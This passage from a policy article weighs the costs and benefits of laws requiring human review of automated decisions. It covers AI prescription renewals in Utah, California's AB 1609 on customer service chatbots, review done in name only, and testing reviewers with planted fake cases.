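California's new privacy rules use a similar incentive. From 2027, businesses that leave significant decisions to automated systems must let people opt out, but they can avoid this by offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Elliott calls this a loophole for companies. But it may lead more of them to offer appeals, because appeals could cost less than running a separate manual process for everyone who opts out.

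### Who pays for these rules, and who gains

Requiring human review can leave poorer people without the service at all. Someone who would pay $1 for an AI answer but not $11 for a reviewed one gets no answer. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and some of them may stop taking a drug if they can't renew the prescription through AI.

Suppose a doctor's review would prevent serious harm to one patient in 5,000, but its cost or delay led one in 100 to stop treatment. If one in 50 of those who stopped suffered serious harm, the review would cause as much harm as it prevented. Utah's AI office cites an estimate that patients' failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, but his figure includes people who can't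 afford the drug, and a faster renewal won't help them.

Governments can limit this harm by requiring review only for riskier cases, as Utah's office proposed for blood thinners, or by paying for the review. Exempting free services also protects cheap access, but it leaves their users without the new right. InternetWorks, an industry group, warned that AB 1609 would bring "higher prices or fewer services" and push agents to hurry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected to an earlier version of the bill with a five-minute limit. Legislators later raised the limit to 15 minutes and added the option of an appointment.

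A legal requirement can also produce review in name only. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Colorado tries to prevent this by requiring that the reviewer be trained and have the power to overturn the decision, but a reviewer may never use that power.

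Regulators could test whether reviewers catch errors rather than rely on their job titles. Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A state could add fake, unsafe prescription renewals to a doctor's queue, stop them before they reached a pharmacy, and publish how many each company's doctors caught. The fake cases would also give reviewers more practice at finding errors as real ones became rarer.

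Critics also suspect that these rules protect jobs, as New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol protected established full-service stations from a cheaper rival. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, says resistance to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. A communications workers' union sponsored AB 1609. But Doctronic has a financial interest too, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no medical practice to protect, supported the board's call for a suspension. Utah's own AI office accepted some of the board members' medical concerns, including the one about flecainide.

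A mandate can favour large companies even if nobody intends it, because it would be hardest on small services, which have fewer patients to share the cost of keeping a doctor on duty. AB 1609 avoids this by applying only to big companies. States could also let more professions do the checking. A pharmacist could review many routine renewals at lower cost than a doctor, which would still keep a qualified person in the process.
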